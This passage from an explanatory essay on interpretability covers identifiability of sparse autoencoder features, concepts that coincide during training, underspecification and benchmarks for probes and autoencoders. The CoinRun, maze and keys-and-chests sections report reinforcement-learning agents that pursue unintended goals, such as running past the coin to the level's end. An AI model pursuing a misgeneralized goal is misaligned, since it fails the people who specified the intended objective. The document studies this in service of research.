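With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 samples and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), t is about 0.023. The winner may score up to 0.023 too high and the best concept on the list up to 0.023 too low, so the winner's true accuracy is at most 0.046 below the best concept's. For a label that fits every sample, the earlier formula gives a much tighter bound, and the label disagrees with the feature on at most about 0.1% of inputs.

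The length of the list has little effect on the margin. With a million concepts, the margin rises only to 0.030. If the list contained every ten-token label from a vocabulary of 50,000, each with a fixed meaning, the margin would be 0.075. But the guarantee can't cover every possible concept. The natural logarithm of the number of possible concepts is about 0.69 times the number of possible inputs, so the margin falls below 1 only when the sample is about a third as large as the set of possible inputs, a size that no sample of photographs or text will ever reach.

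Rare concepts are a more practical difficulty, because even a poor label for one can have accuracy close to 1, and a margin of 0.023 is then too wide to be useful. IoU better separates good labels from poor ones, but its margin depends on the number of inputs where the unit fires or the concept applies. If only 100 of the 10,000 samples are such inputs, the margin grows tenfold, to 0.23.

Yan and colleagues checked the theory on simulated units and concepts. They created 1,000 concepts that each applied to between 0.01% and 10% of inputs, used a sample to choose the concept that best matched a unit, and compared its true score with the highest true score among all 1,000. Over 1,000 repetitions, the shortfall shrank in proportion to 1/√n, as the theory predicts, so halving it took a sample four times as large. In a separate simulation with a concept that applied to 0.1% of inputs, recall and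 AUC needed far more data than IoU or precision.

The resampling method repeats the labelling on many data sets drawn from the probing data. A second theorem gives a minimum probability that the resulting set of labels contains the right concept. It assumes that the right concept is on the list and that its true score is higher than every other concept's by some amount Δ. When the score is accuracy, the chance that a single run with N concepts and n samples picks the wrong concept is at most 2N·e^(−nΔ²/2). With 1,000 concepts and 10,000 samples, this bound is 0.7% for a lead of 0.05, but for a lead of 0.01 it is above 1 and guarantees nothing. If another concept applies to the same inputs as the right one throughout the distribution, Δ is 0 and the theorem doesn't apply.

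Another weakness is that the theorem combines the runs as if they were independent, although every resampled data set comes from the same probing data. If those data happen to favour the wrong concept, most runs will make the same mistake, so the stated probability seems too high.

The resampling itself is still a useful check, and its results vary with the network. On the image classifier ResNet-50, a unit's most frequent label appeared in 79% of runs on average with Network Dissection and 67% with CLIP-Dissect. On another classifier, ConvNeXt, the figures were 28% and 54%, so CLIP-Dissect was the more stable method there.

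These guarantees do not cover concepts missing from the list, or inputs from a distribution other than the one sampled. For example, a label with a true accuracy of 0.99 on American streets could have any accuracy on Japanese streets.

### What unlimited data leave open

So far the investigator has only had to name a given feature, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) also has to find the features. Researchers call a method identifiable if, given enough data, it recovers the true underlying variables up to harmless changes such as reordering or rescaling. A large sample is not enough to ensure this, because several different sets of variables may fit even the full data distribution.

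A disentangled representation has a separate coordinate for each factor that produced the data, such as the size of an object or the brightness of the light. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove that, without further assumptions, no method is guaranteed to find one from unlabelled data alone.

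A simple example shows why. Suppose a program draws pictures by choosing a size z₁ and a brightness z₂ independently, each from a standard bell curve. Now define

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

These two quantities are also independent, and each follows a standard bell curve. A second program could choose u₁ and u₂, convert them into a size and a brightness, and draw the same pictures equally often. Nobody can tell from the pictures alone which program made them. But a feature that tracks only size is disentangled for the first program and a mixture of u₁ and u₂ for the second.

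The theorem extends this to any set of two or more independent factors that vary continuously. One can reshape each factor's distribution into a bell curve, rotate as above, and then undo the reshaping. There are infinitely many such mixtures, and in each, a change in one original factor changes all the new ones. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that the result holds even with infinite data.

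The theorem is about arbitrary data sets, and Locatello and colleagues accept that real data may have structure that a method could exploit. To do so, the method's assumptions must favour one solution and match how the data arose. In practice this didn't happen reliably. They trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven data sets, and the random starting point and the settings mattered more than the choice of method. They also found no way to identify the good models without labels for the true factors.

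In their 2026 position paper, Joshi and colleagues apply the same reasoning to autoencoders. Mixing the coordinates after the encoder and reversing the mixing before the decoder leaves the reconstruction error unchanged. An SAE's sparsity penalty distinguishes between the two versions, because mixing usually makes more coefficients non-zero. But several sparse dictionaries may do about equally well, so a low training loss doesn't show that an SAE has found the only set of features.

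### What paired inputs add

One way to remove the ambiguity is to collect pairs of inputs that differ in only some respects. In the example above, two pictures that differ only in size have different values of both u₁ and u₂. Enough pairs of this kind favour describing the pictures by size and brightness, because that description needs fewer changes to account for the differences.

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, turn this idea into a theorem. Their autoencoder receives the difference between the network's activations on two texts and rewrites it using a few learned directions. Nobody has to label what changed. They suppose that a list of underlying variables c, such as sentiment and topic, generates each text, and they make four assumptions:

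1. The activations are a linear function of the variables, h = Ac.
2. Different changes in the variables that vary within pairs produce different changes in the activations. The layer therefore needs at least as many neurons as there are such variables.
3. The changes are diverse enough that their combinations cover every possible change in those variables.
4. For any two of those variables, some pairs change the first and leave the second fixed. The amounts of change also vary continuously.

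Variables that stay the same within each pair cancel out, so the autoencoder doesn't have to represent the possibly enormous number of things a network encodes.

Given the first three assumptions, minimising reconstruction error recovers the changes up to an invertible matrix. This result is weak because each learned direction may still mix all the variables. The main theorem adds the fourth assumption and limits the average number of non-zero coefficients to the average number of variables that change. The learned directions then match the variables one to one, apart from their order and scale. In outline, every optimal solution must reconstruct the differences perfectly, so it can differ from the truth only by an invertible matrix. If that matrix mixed variables, the average number of non-zero coefficients would exceed the limit.

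The fourth assumption rules out data in which sentiment changes in every pair and topic changes in only some. In such data, a direction that responds to sentiment plus a little topic is just as sparse as one for sentiment alone, because the change in sentiment already makes its coefficient non-zero in every pair. The data must also include pairs in which topic changes and sentiment doesn't. But no pair has to change only one variable. With three variables, it is enough if two change in each pair and every combination of two occurs.

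The properties must also be continuous, which excludes yes-or-no properties such as "contains a stop sign". When such a property changes, it changes by +1 or −1. If two of them change together, either the sum or the difference of their changes is zero, so a mixed description that uses the sum and difference needs only one non-zero coefficient where the true description needs two. If both properties change together in 60% of pairs and each changes alone in 20%, the true description uses 1.6 non-zero coefficients on average and the mixed one uses 1.4, so choosing the sparser description would give the wrong answer.

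The theorem also assumes that the researcher knows how many variables vary and how many change in an average pair. Joshi and colleagues could not know this for real text, so they gave the autoencoder as many directions as the layer has neurons and limited the total size of the coefficients rather than their number. The proof therefore doesn't strictly cover the models they trained, but in their tests these models recovered known concepts better than ordinary SAEs did.

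Data from several environments can serve a similar purpose to pairs. Joshi and colleagues note in their position paper that recovering the variables and the causal relations between them typically requires observations under several interventions on those variables. The investigator still has to name the directions the method recovers.

### Concepts as regions of activation space

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, ask which concepts an SAE could represent. They too treat a concept as a set of inputs, but they represent each input as a point h in the network's activation space. In an ordinary SAE, a feature is active when w·h + b > 0, which means that h lies on one side of a flat boundary. Several features pick out the region where all of them are active.

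They distinguish three degrees of match between a region and a concept:

- In detection, the region contains every case of the concept, apart from a set with probability zero, but it may contain other things too.
- In separation, the region contains every case of the concept and no other input in the data.
- In approximation, the region and the concept match to within a stated error across the whole space, including places where there are no data.

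On American photographs, a region that separates "stop sign" from everything else does the same for "red octagon". The two concepts can be distinguished only by how well the region approximates each one. Small errors on the data don't guarantee small errors elsewhere, because the two measurements may weight parts of the space differently.

The theorems use the convex hull of a set of points, which is the smallest region that contains the points and every straight line between them. A single feature can separate a concept exactly when the convex hull of its cases shares no point with the convex hull of the non-cases or that hull's boundary. Several features together can separate it when the hull of the cases contains no non-cases and no points that the non-cases come arbitrarily close to.

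For example, suppose the inputs are points on a line. If a concept's only case is at 1 and there are non-cases at 0 and 2, no single boundary separates them, but a feature active above 0.5 and another active below 1.5 do so together, because 1 is the only one of the three points where both are active. If the cases are at 0 and 2 and the non-case is at 1, no such combination works, because features that are all active at 0 and 2 are also all active at 1.

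These conditions are easy to meet with a small sample. In a space of d dimensions, a flat boundary can nearly always divide d + 1 or fewer points into any two groups. In a layer of several hundred neurons, such a boundary can therefore split sixty pictures into two arbitrary halves just as well as into stop signs and other pictures. A direction that perfectly divides a few dozen examples is weak evidence that the network uses the concept.

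Combining features also increases the number of concepts that an SAE might distinguish. A dictionary of 16,384 features can represent at most 16,384 concepts with one feature each, but up to about 134 million if each concept can use one or two features. The actual number could be lower, since many pairs of features may never be active together. Zhang and colleagues note that their theorems show what some choice of weights could represent, and that training may not find those weights.

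Researchers can directly test whether any combination of features in a finished SAE picks out a concept exactly. They collect all the features that are active on every case of the concept, then find all the inputs that activate every one of those features. If these inputs include anything besides the concept's cases, no combination of features in that SAE picks out the concept exactly. The test does not distinguish between human concepts that lead to the same set of inputs.

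One study examined 36 sparse autoencoders for the language model Gemma-2-2B, using tokens grouped by their first letter. For each letter, the researchers took the most selective feature that fired on at least 70% of the tokens beginning with it. The feature closely matched the letter in only 5% of cases. The feature for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", and seemed to respond to a "b" near the start of the token. A rule written to describe this feature scored 0.93 on held-out tokens, but its F1-score on the whole vocabulary was only 0.55.

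### Many explanations of a fully tested network

The ambiguity can remain even when researchers can test every input and read every weight. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied a network with two layers of three hidden neurons that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has only four possible inputs, apart from small amounts of random noise, so if several explanations fit, missing data is not the reason.

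They first listed every sub-network that gives the right answers by itself, and found 85. For each one, they looked for ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when exactly one is 1, and 2 when both are 1. With a threshold of 0.5 it computes OR, and with a threshold of 1.5 it computes AND. Later neurons limit which interpretations can be combined, but each sub-network still had about 536 consistent interpretations on average.

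They then worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms for XOR and searching for places where the network might carry them out. A match counted only if changing the neurons had the same effect as changing the corresponding step of the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

These numbers grew quickly in larger networks. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of sub-network interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the trained networks had exactly one interpretation in the first search, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match in the second. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to four gates.

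Such large totals may exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues counted two explanations as incompatible if they placed the same algorithm in different neurons, and some of these may describe one redundant process in different ways. However, they excluded trivial differences such as swapping the names of 0 and 1, and the two algorithms in the second search take different steps.

Their networks are also tiny. They found 3,209 working sub-networks in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, but even that network is far from a language model. They suggest that stricter tests could narrow the choice, for example by requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. Preferring the explanation with the fewest parts still left more than one candidate, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good enough reason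 to reject a completely different explanation.

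## Experiments in which two concepts coincide during training

Theorems can show which concepts are consistent with a data set, but they seldom predict which of those concepts a network will learn. To find out, researchers train a network on data constructed so that two properties always occur together, then test it on inputs that have only one of them.

The simplest case needs a single unit with two inputs. Suppose the unit computes

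y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

where x₁ measures how red a sign is and x₂ how octagonal it is, and suppose x₂ = 2x₁ for every sign in the training data. If t is the correct output and the loss L is ½(y − t)², gradient descent uses the derivatives

∂L/∂w₁ = (y − t)x₁ and ∂L/∂w₂ = (y − t)x₂ = 2(y − t)x₁

The derivative for w₂ is always twice the derivative for w₁, so if both weights start at zero, w₂ equals 2w₁ after every step. The inputs x₁ and x₂ then contribute w₁x₁ and 4w₁x₁ to the output, so x₂ supplies four fifths of it.

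Let the correct output be x₁. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 then fit the training data perfectly, including those of a unit that uses only redness (weights 1 and 0) and one that uses only shape (0 and 0.5). Gradient descent ends at 0.2 and 0.4, the smallest weights that fit. This agrees with a general result for linear models that D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) use in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. The resulting unit responds to both properties, with an output of 0.2 for a sign with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and 0.8 for one with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 2.

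The four-to-one split depends on the scale of the inputs and the starting weights, not on what redness or shape means. If the engineers had recorded x₂ in units ten times as large, x₂ would be 0.2x₁, and its share of the output would fall from 80% to about 4%. With the original scale and starting weights of 1 and −0.5, the unit ends with weights of 1.2 and −0.1. It still fits the training data perfectly, but now it depends mainly on redness.

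### Easy and difficult properties

In networks with many layers, factors other than scale can also favour a property. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, drew training sets from 100,000 pictures of objects that varied in shape, texture and colour. In some sets, two of these properties coincided perfectly. For instance, every triangle might be red and every trapezoid orange, so a network could answer correctly using either shape or colour. After training the networks, they used probes to measure how accurately they could read each property from the upper layers.

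When colour and shape coincided, colour was much easier to read from the network. When shape and texture coincided, shape was easier. This held for two different image architectures. In some layers, the harder-to-read property was even harder to read than before training, although it predicted the answer perfectly. Colour was also easiest to read, followed by shape and then texture, in untrained networks with random weights. Hermann and Lampinen therefore suggest probing an untrained network to predict, with little compute, which properties it will use after training.

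In a further experiment, Hermann and Lampinen tested which properties a network uses, since it may not use everything that a probe can read. Each input was a string of 32 zeros and ones. Half of the string carried an easy property, which a single linear layer can extract, and the other half carried a difficult one, which requires several layers. The researchers kept the difficult property in agreement with the correct answer 90% of the time and varied how often the easy one agreed. To see which property a trained network relied on, they tested it on strings in which the other property no longer predicted the answer. Networks preferred the easy property even when it was right only 80% of the time, so a learning bias can lead a network to rely on the less predictive of two properties.

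There were only 256 training examples, though, and the outcome might have been different with more. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain such choices as a trade-off between two costs, that of describing a rule and that of describing the data once the rule is known. In simplified form, a rule that takes K bits to state and leaves e bits of uncertainty per example has a total cost over n examples of

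K + n·e

A complex rule takes more bits to state but may leave less uncertainty. If it takes 1,000 more bits to state and saves a tenth of a bit per example, it gives the shorter total description after 10,000 examples. In Hermann and Lampinen's experiment, relying on the 90% property instead of the 80% one would save about 0.25 bits per example, or 65 bits in total, which may be less than the extra bits needed to state a more complicated rule. Marty and colleagues report that, as the training data grew on a partly synthetic benchmark, networks moved from simple shortcuts to complex properties in the same order as an ideal compressor.

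If two properties coincide perfectly, however, the complex rule has no advantage over the simpler one on any example. On this account, more data of the same kind would never make a network switch to the complex rule.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues in which each input joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph. One class always paired the digit 0 with a car, and the other always paired 1 with a truck. The trained networks relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph with one from the other class made no difference. Larger networks, combinations of several networks and training on deliberately disturbed inputs all gave the same result. The 2026 paper reports that a method based on the network's leading spectral components does find networks that use the photographs, so the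 reliance on digits may depend on how researchers train the networks or look for what they have learned.

Other studies suggest that newer architectures have biases at least as strong. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) reports that recent experiments on transformers, the architecture behind most language models, found a simplicity bias so extreme that researchers could construct noisy data sets that the networks failed to learn from.

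### Properties that a network has learned equally well

A preference for easy properties also affects a network's internal activity when the data are unambiguous. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to report two statistically independent properties through separate outputs. The easy property was the value of a single input, and the difficult one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks learned to report both without error on new data, yet the easy property accounted for far more of the variation in the layer just before the output. A plot of the two main directions of variation showed two clusters that depended only on the easy property.

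Lampinen and colleagues could reverse the network's answer about one property without affecting its answer about the other by adding a suitable vector to the activations. The difficult property needed a much smaller vector. The difficult property was therefore just as much a part of the computation, but a researcher who looked only at the strongest activity would have missed it and named that activity after the easy property.

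The order of learning explains part of the gap, which narrowed but did not close when the networks learned the difficult property first. Properties present in 10% of the training examples also accounted for less variation than equally difficult ones present in 50%. *Representation biases* (2025), a later discussion of these results, cites similar biases in larger models trained on more natural data.

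A researcher who knows only that two properties coincided in the training data cannot safely assume that the network represents the one that is easier to learn more strongly. When Lampinen and colleagues trained image networks to report colour, texture and shape, colour was the easiest to learn. Colour dominated the activity of ordinary convolutional networks, but shape dominated in ResNets, which have extra connections that skip layers. When each picture contained several objects and each question had only two possible answers, the ResNets represented colour and texture more strongly than shape.

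### Equally accurate networks that disagree

In the two-input example, the final weights depended on the starting weights. D'Amour and colleagues found the same dependence in full-sized systems and called it underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data but behave differently on other data.

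They trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and other random choices. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on pixelated ones. On a separate collection that showed familiar objects in unusual settings, two copies disagreed on about half of the images, compared with 16% for the ordinary test set.

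D'Amour and colleagues also trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to judge how similar two sentences are. All were about equally accurate. To measure reliance on gender stereotypes, they compared each version's scores for sentence pairs such as "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking" with its scores for the matching pairs about a man. They then correlated the differences with the actual percentage of women in each profession. The correlation was 0.3 for some versions and 0.7 for others, so the data and the architecture did not determine how much a version relied on gender.

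D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from cases in which a shortcut is the best predictor in the training data. For example, a network for diagnosing skin cancer learned to rely on the ink that surgeons draw around suspicious spots. The ink reflects a doctor's judgement, so using it improves a network's accuracy on those pictures. Identically trained networks should all share a defect that arises this way. If they differ, something as arbitrary as the seed has helped determine which predictor each network learned.

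Sometimes models trained from different random seeds fall into two groups. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes small language models that learn to turn statements into questions. The correct question for "The seal that can swim will sleep" is "Will the seal that can swim sleep?", which moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front. A rule based on word order, such as moving the first auxiliary verb, works for simpler sentences but here produces "Can the seal that swim will sleep?" The training data fit both kinds of rule. On test sentences where the two rules give different answers, a model scores 100% if it has learned the rule based on sentence structure and 0% if it has learned the one based on word order.

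When 90% of the training data encouraged the structural rule, most six-layer models scored 100% but some scored 0%, so few scored near the six-layer average. Three-layer models clustered around 70%, which means that they applied neither rule consistently.

These results show that researchers may be able to infer from a training set and an architecture that one rule is more likely, but they have to test a particular network to know which rule it follows.

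### A coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiment of this kind uses reinforcement learning, in which a network called an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. In CoinRun, a simple video game, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to test whether agents can complete levels they were not trained on. The game can generate any number of levels, but the coin is always at the far right, so going to the coin and going to the end of the level coincide in all of them.

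In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on video game levels where the coin was always at the end, then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, even though only the coin had earned a reward in training.

This can be hard to see from the success rate alone. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up, an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference could easily come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava rather than from aiming for the coin, because coins often lie in the agent's path.

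Varying the coin's position in training changed the outcome, even when the training levels did not cover every position equally. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the levels, their agents were much more likely to go for it at test time, and a higher percentage helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with the coin placed anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level, and the resulting agent could find coins anywhere in a test level.

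A maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues was less encouraging. They first trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and it still went to that corner after they moved the cheese. They then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though location no longer predicted the cheese's exact position. How much a researcher has to weaken a coincidence apparently depends on the task.

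During training, there was a wall next to the coin, so the agent might have learned "go to the wall" rather than "go to the end of the level". To test this, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept going right.

This agent has an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward to expect and helps to train the actor. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference. Although the two parts had trained together on the same levels, the actor seemed to follow a direction while the critic's estimates seemed to depend on location, so a label that fits a network's behaviour may be wrong for one of its parts.

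In another maze, the agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line. The test mazes contained a red line and a yellow gem, and the agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Both "yellow" and "line" fit the training data, but the network's biases favoured colour.

Two concepts can cause problems even if they coincide imperfectly during training. In a game with keys and chests, the agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and each one used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key was a good strategy. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Keys had helped the agent get rewards during training but had not always been present with them, much as the frog's response to small dark objects helped it get food.

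### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

A person could state the competing rules in these games in a few words, but a network may instead learn something with no obvious name. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting their suns. It predicted a planet's next position almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of the variation that the predictions explain) above 0.9999 on orbits it had not seen.

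There are at least two good ways to do this. Kepler described the shape of a planet's path, an ellipse with the sun at one focus, so a network could fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue along it. Newton explained the path by a force that depends on the masses m₁ and m₂ and the distance r:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

A network could work out this force and use it to calculate the next movement. On undisturbed orbits, the two methods give the same positions.

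To test whether the network had learned something like Newton's law, Vafa and colleagues briefly trained it further to predict forces. A network that already worked with forces should learn this quickly, but its predictions were poor, even for the planets of our solar system. The researchers then trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fit its predictions. For one sample of systems, the program found F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include distance. The other four samples each gave a different formula, and none resembled Newton's. The same program found the correct law every time when applied to a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

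Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network had learned a collection of rules of thumb. But their test measures how the network extends what it has learned to a new task, so it could miss a representation of force that further training didn't use. The odd formulas also summarize poor predictions, so they may not describe anything the network computes.

Results on the board game Othello suggest more clearly what a network might learn instead of the intended concept. Vafa and colleagues trained networks to predict the next move in a game from the previous moves, then trained them further to reconstruct the board. Incorrect reconstructions often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real board. In separate tests, the networks also treated two different boards more alike if the same moves were legal on both. Labeling one of the networks' features with a particular arrangement of pieces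 may therefore describe it too precisely.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, investigated why the network trained by Vafa and colleagues had not learned Newton's law from orbit data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own random initial vector. These initial vectors did not encode which intervals were adjacent, such as 3,000 and 3,001. Training only partly corrected this, and the best linear readout of a coordinate from the vectors reached an R² of about 0.86. Without accurate positions, a network can hardly calculate the distances it needs to calculate forces.

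Liu and colleagues gave their transformers coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the past positions during training so that small errors would not build up. These networks learned to fit ellipses. Liu and colleagues then limited how far back the network could look, because under Newton's laws the last two positions are enough to calculate the next one if the time between them is short. With only the most recent positions available, the network became Newtonian and developed internal representations of force.

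The network's design determined which of two very successful methods it learned. But Liu and colleagues knew in advance that Newton's law needs only recent positions. In a field where nobody knows the right law, a researcher would have to guess which restriction to impose.

### From the winning rival to a concept

When a network consistently relies on the same one of two coinciding properties, it has a bias that the training data did not supply. This is good evidence against the claim that training leaves every coextensive concept equally likely. It is weaker evidence for any particular label, because the property the network relies on also coincides with other concepts.

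The agent that chose the yellow gem may have been following green light rather than yellow. A screen produces yellow by combining red and green light, so the gem contains green light and a red line does not. An agent following green light would also go to a green object, but mazes with only a yellow gem and a red line cannot separate the two possibilities. In CoinRun, the permeable wall did separate two possible explanations, but only because Langosco and colleagues thought that the wall might matter. They accept that other goals could explain the behaviour in their experiments.

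*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) studies networks trained to classify strings of brackets from 200,000 examples that are consistent with two different rules. One rule accepts a string if its brackets are properly nested, as in "(())". The other requires only equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The test strings have equal numbers but faulty nesting, so a network counts as having learned the nesting rule if it rejects all of them and the equal-numbers rule if it accepts all of them.

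Suppose a network has instead learned to check that a string starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. It would correctly reject ")(" but accept "())(", where the third bracket closes nothing. If the test set contained only strings like ")(", the network would score perfectly and appear to have learned nesting. A varied test set would reveal the difference, but other rules might still agree with nesting on every string in the set.

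The same difficulty affects the Newtonian networks. Liu and colleagues' simplified orbits follow from the equation

d²r/dt² = −GM·r / ‖r‖³

where r is the planet's position relative to the sun and GM is always 1. The planet's own mass doesn't appear, so force and acceleration differ at most by a constant factor. A direction that tracks one therefore tracks the other equally well. "Force" is a reasonable name for it, but "acceleration" would be just as accurate, and choosing between them would need planets of different masses.

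Most of these experiments measure a network's behavior, while an interpretability researcher wants to name a feature inside it. An agent that runs to the right may contain a unit that responds to coins but has little effect on its moves. To connect the property a network uses to a particular feature, researchers need to change the feature's activation and observe the effect, as Lampinen and colleagues did for their easy and difficult properties.

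### What retraining shows about selection

In teleosemantics, the concept assigned to a feature depends on which property the feature was selected for. Retraining on edited data might seem to identify that property directly. If engineers remove a property from the data and retrain the network, the property was presumably needed if the feature no longer develops, and presumably irrelevant if it still does.

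The two-input unit shows why this can fail. Suppose the engineers set x₁ to zero in all the training data but keep the correct outputs. The unit then learns to use only x₂, with a weight of 0.5. If they set x₂ to zero instead, it learns to use only x₁, with a weight of 1. Each edit alone suggests that the removed property was unnecessary, yet both properties shaped the original unit. Retraining shows what a unit would have learned from different data, and when either of two properties would have been enough, this differs from what it originally learned.

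Retraining is also unreliable if researchers compare only one network from each data set. Among the six-layer language models, some networks trained on the same data followed the structural rule and others followed the rule based on word order. If a researcher edited the data and the next network followed a different rule, either the edit or the new seed might have caused the change. To tell which, researchers would need to train many networks on each version of the data. Even then, they would learn only how likely a kind of feature is to develop, and a feature in a particular network could be an exception.

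In CoinRun, agents retrained with the coin in random places go for it, so the coin's fixed position must help to explain why the original agents did not. Whether this result also shows what the original agents' rightward movement was selected for depends on the theory. Only the coin produced a reward, and moving right led to the coin. Under a theory like Millikan's, the movement would have been selected for reaching the coin, because that made it successful. Under one like Neander's, it would have been selected for responding to a direction or position. The retrained agents behave the same way under either theory, so their behaviour doesn't decide between the two.

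Engineers could avoid the problems of retraining by examining the original training history. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that every weight, activation and gradient can be recorded during training. For the two-input unit, this record would show that each step changed the output through both x₁ and x₂, always in the ratio one to four. Both properties made a difference, unlike colour in Sober's toy, which had no effect on which balls fell through. The unit was therefore selected for responding to both. A theory that assigns the unit only "red" or only "octagonal" needs a reason beyond the unit's training history to leave out the other.

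## Tests of interpretability tools on known and correlated concepts

When two properties coincide in a network's training data, retraining experiments can show which one the network tends to learn. A similar problem arises with probes and SAEs because they also learn from data, in which two concepts may coincide even if the network distinguishes them. To test how well these tools separate such concepts, researchers keep the network fixed and run the tools on text whose correct labels they already know.

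### Sentences with four known concepts

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated 382,459 sentences from a grammar that set four concepts in each sentence: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. They then raised the correlation between positive sentiment and science in steps from 0 to 1.0 by sampling positive science sentences more often. The 1,007 sentences they kept for testing had no such correlation.

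They ran the sentences through two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and trained several tools on the activations:

- Linear probes, one for each value of a concept, such as "past tense" or "science".
- ReLU SAEs, which use a sparsity penalty like the one in the standard formula.
- Top-K SAEs, which have no penalty and simply keep the k largest activations for each input.
- SpADE SAEs, in which a unit's activation depends on how close the network's activations are to a learned point.
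- Sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from the difference between the activations on two sentences and have the identifiability theorem of Joshi and colleagues behind them.

For each concept value, Mueller and colleagues picked the feature whose activation correlated most strongly with it on the training sentences, then measured the correlation on the test sentences. The average over concepts is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 if every concept has a feature that correlates perfectly with it.

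The probes scored well above every autoencoder until the correlation between the two concepts reached 0.9. Their scores held steady up to a correlation of 0.5 and then declined. SpADE's scores did the same but were lower. The shift autoencoders' scores held steady up to 1.0, and these autoencoders and the Top-K SAEs were among the best autoencoders throughout. SAEs that other researchers had trained on large collections of ordinary text did about as well as the best ones trained on the generated sentences. The shift autoencoders read the final layer of each model while the others read a middle layer, so some of the difference between them may come from the layer.

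Probes should be expected to do better, because they learn from the correct labels. But the SAEs' scores were far below 1 even when the concepts were uncorrelated. Mueller and colleagues found that a simple classifier could recover every concept almost perfectly from an SAE's full set of features, and that most features were useful for predicting only one concept. The scores were low because each concept was spread over many features. A classifier restricted to a small number of features usually needed about ten before its performance levelled off, and with ReLU SAEs it was still improving at that point.

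Spreading a concept across several features lowers the score even if every feature is perfectly selective. Suppose a quarter of the sentences are about science, and ten features each fire on a different tenth of those sentences and on nothing else. Each feature then has a precision of 1, but its correlation with "science" is only 0.28. If a researcher labels one of these features "science", the feature will miss 90% of the science sentences, and a narrower label may fit it much better.

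### What a correlation of 1.0 left in the data

Mueller and colleagues state that no method can separate two concepts that are completely correlated in its data without further assumptions. This seems to conflict with the shift autoencoders' steady score at 1.0. A possible explanation is that the team sampled extra positive sentences only within science and kept the three sentiments equally common in the other domains.

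On that description, every science sentence is positive at the highest setting, but a third of the sentences about news, fantasy and other subjects are positive as well. If the four domains are equally common, science makes up 25% of the sentences and positive sentences make up 50%. The ordinary correlation coefficient between the two is then

(0.25 − 0.25 × 0.5) / √(0.25 × 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.58

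"Science" and "positive" do not apply to exactly the same sentences in this set. Two fantasy sentences can differ in sentiment, and two positive sentences can come from different domains, one fantasy and one science. A shift autoencoder receives both kinds of pair, which roughly meets the theorem's requirement, although the theorem covers only properties that vary continuously.

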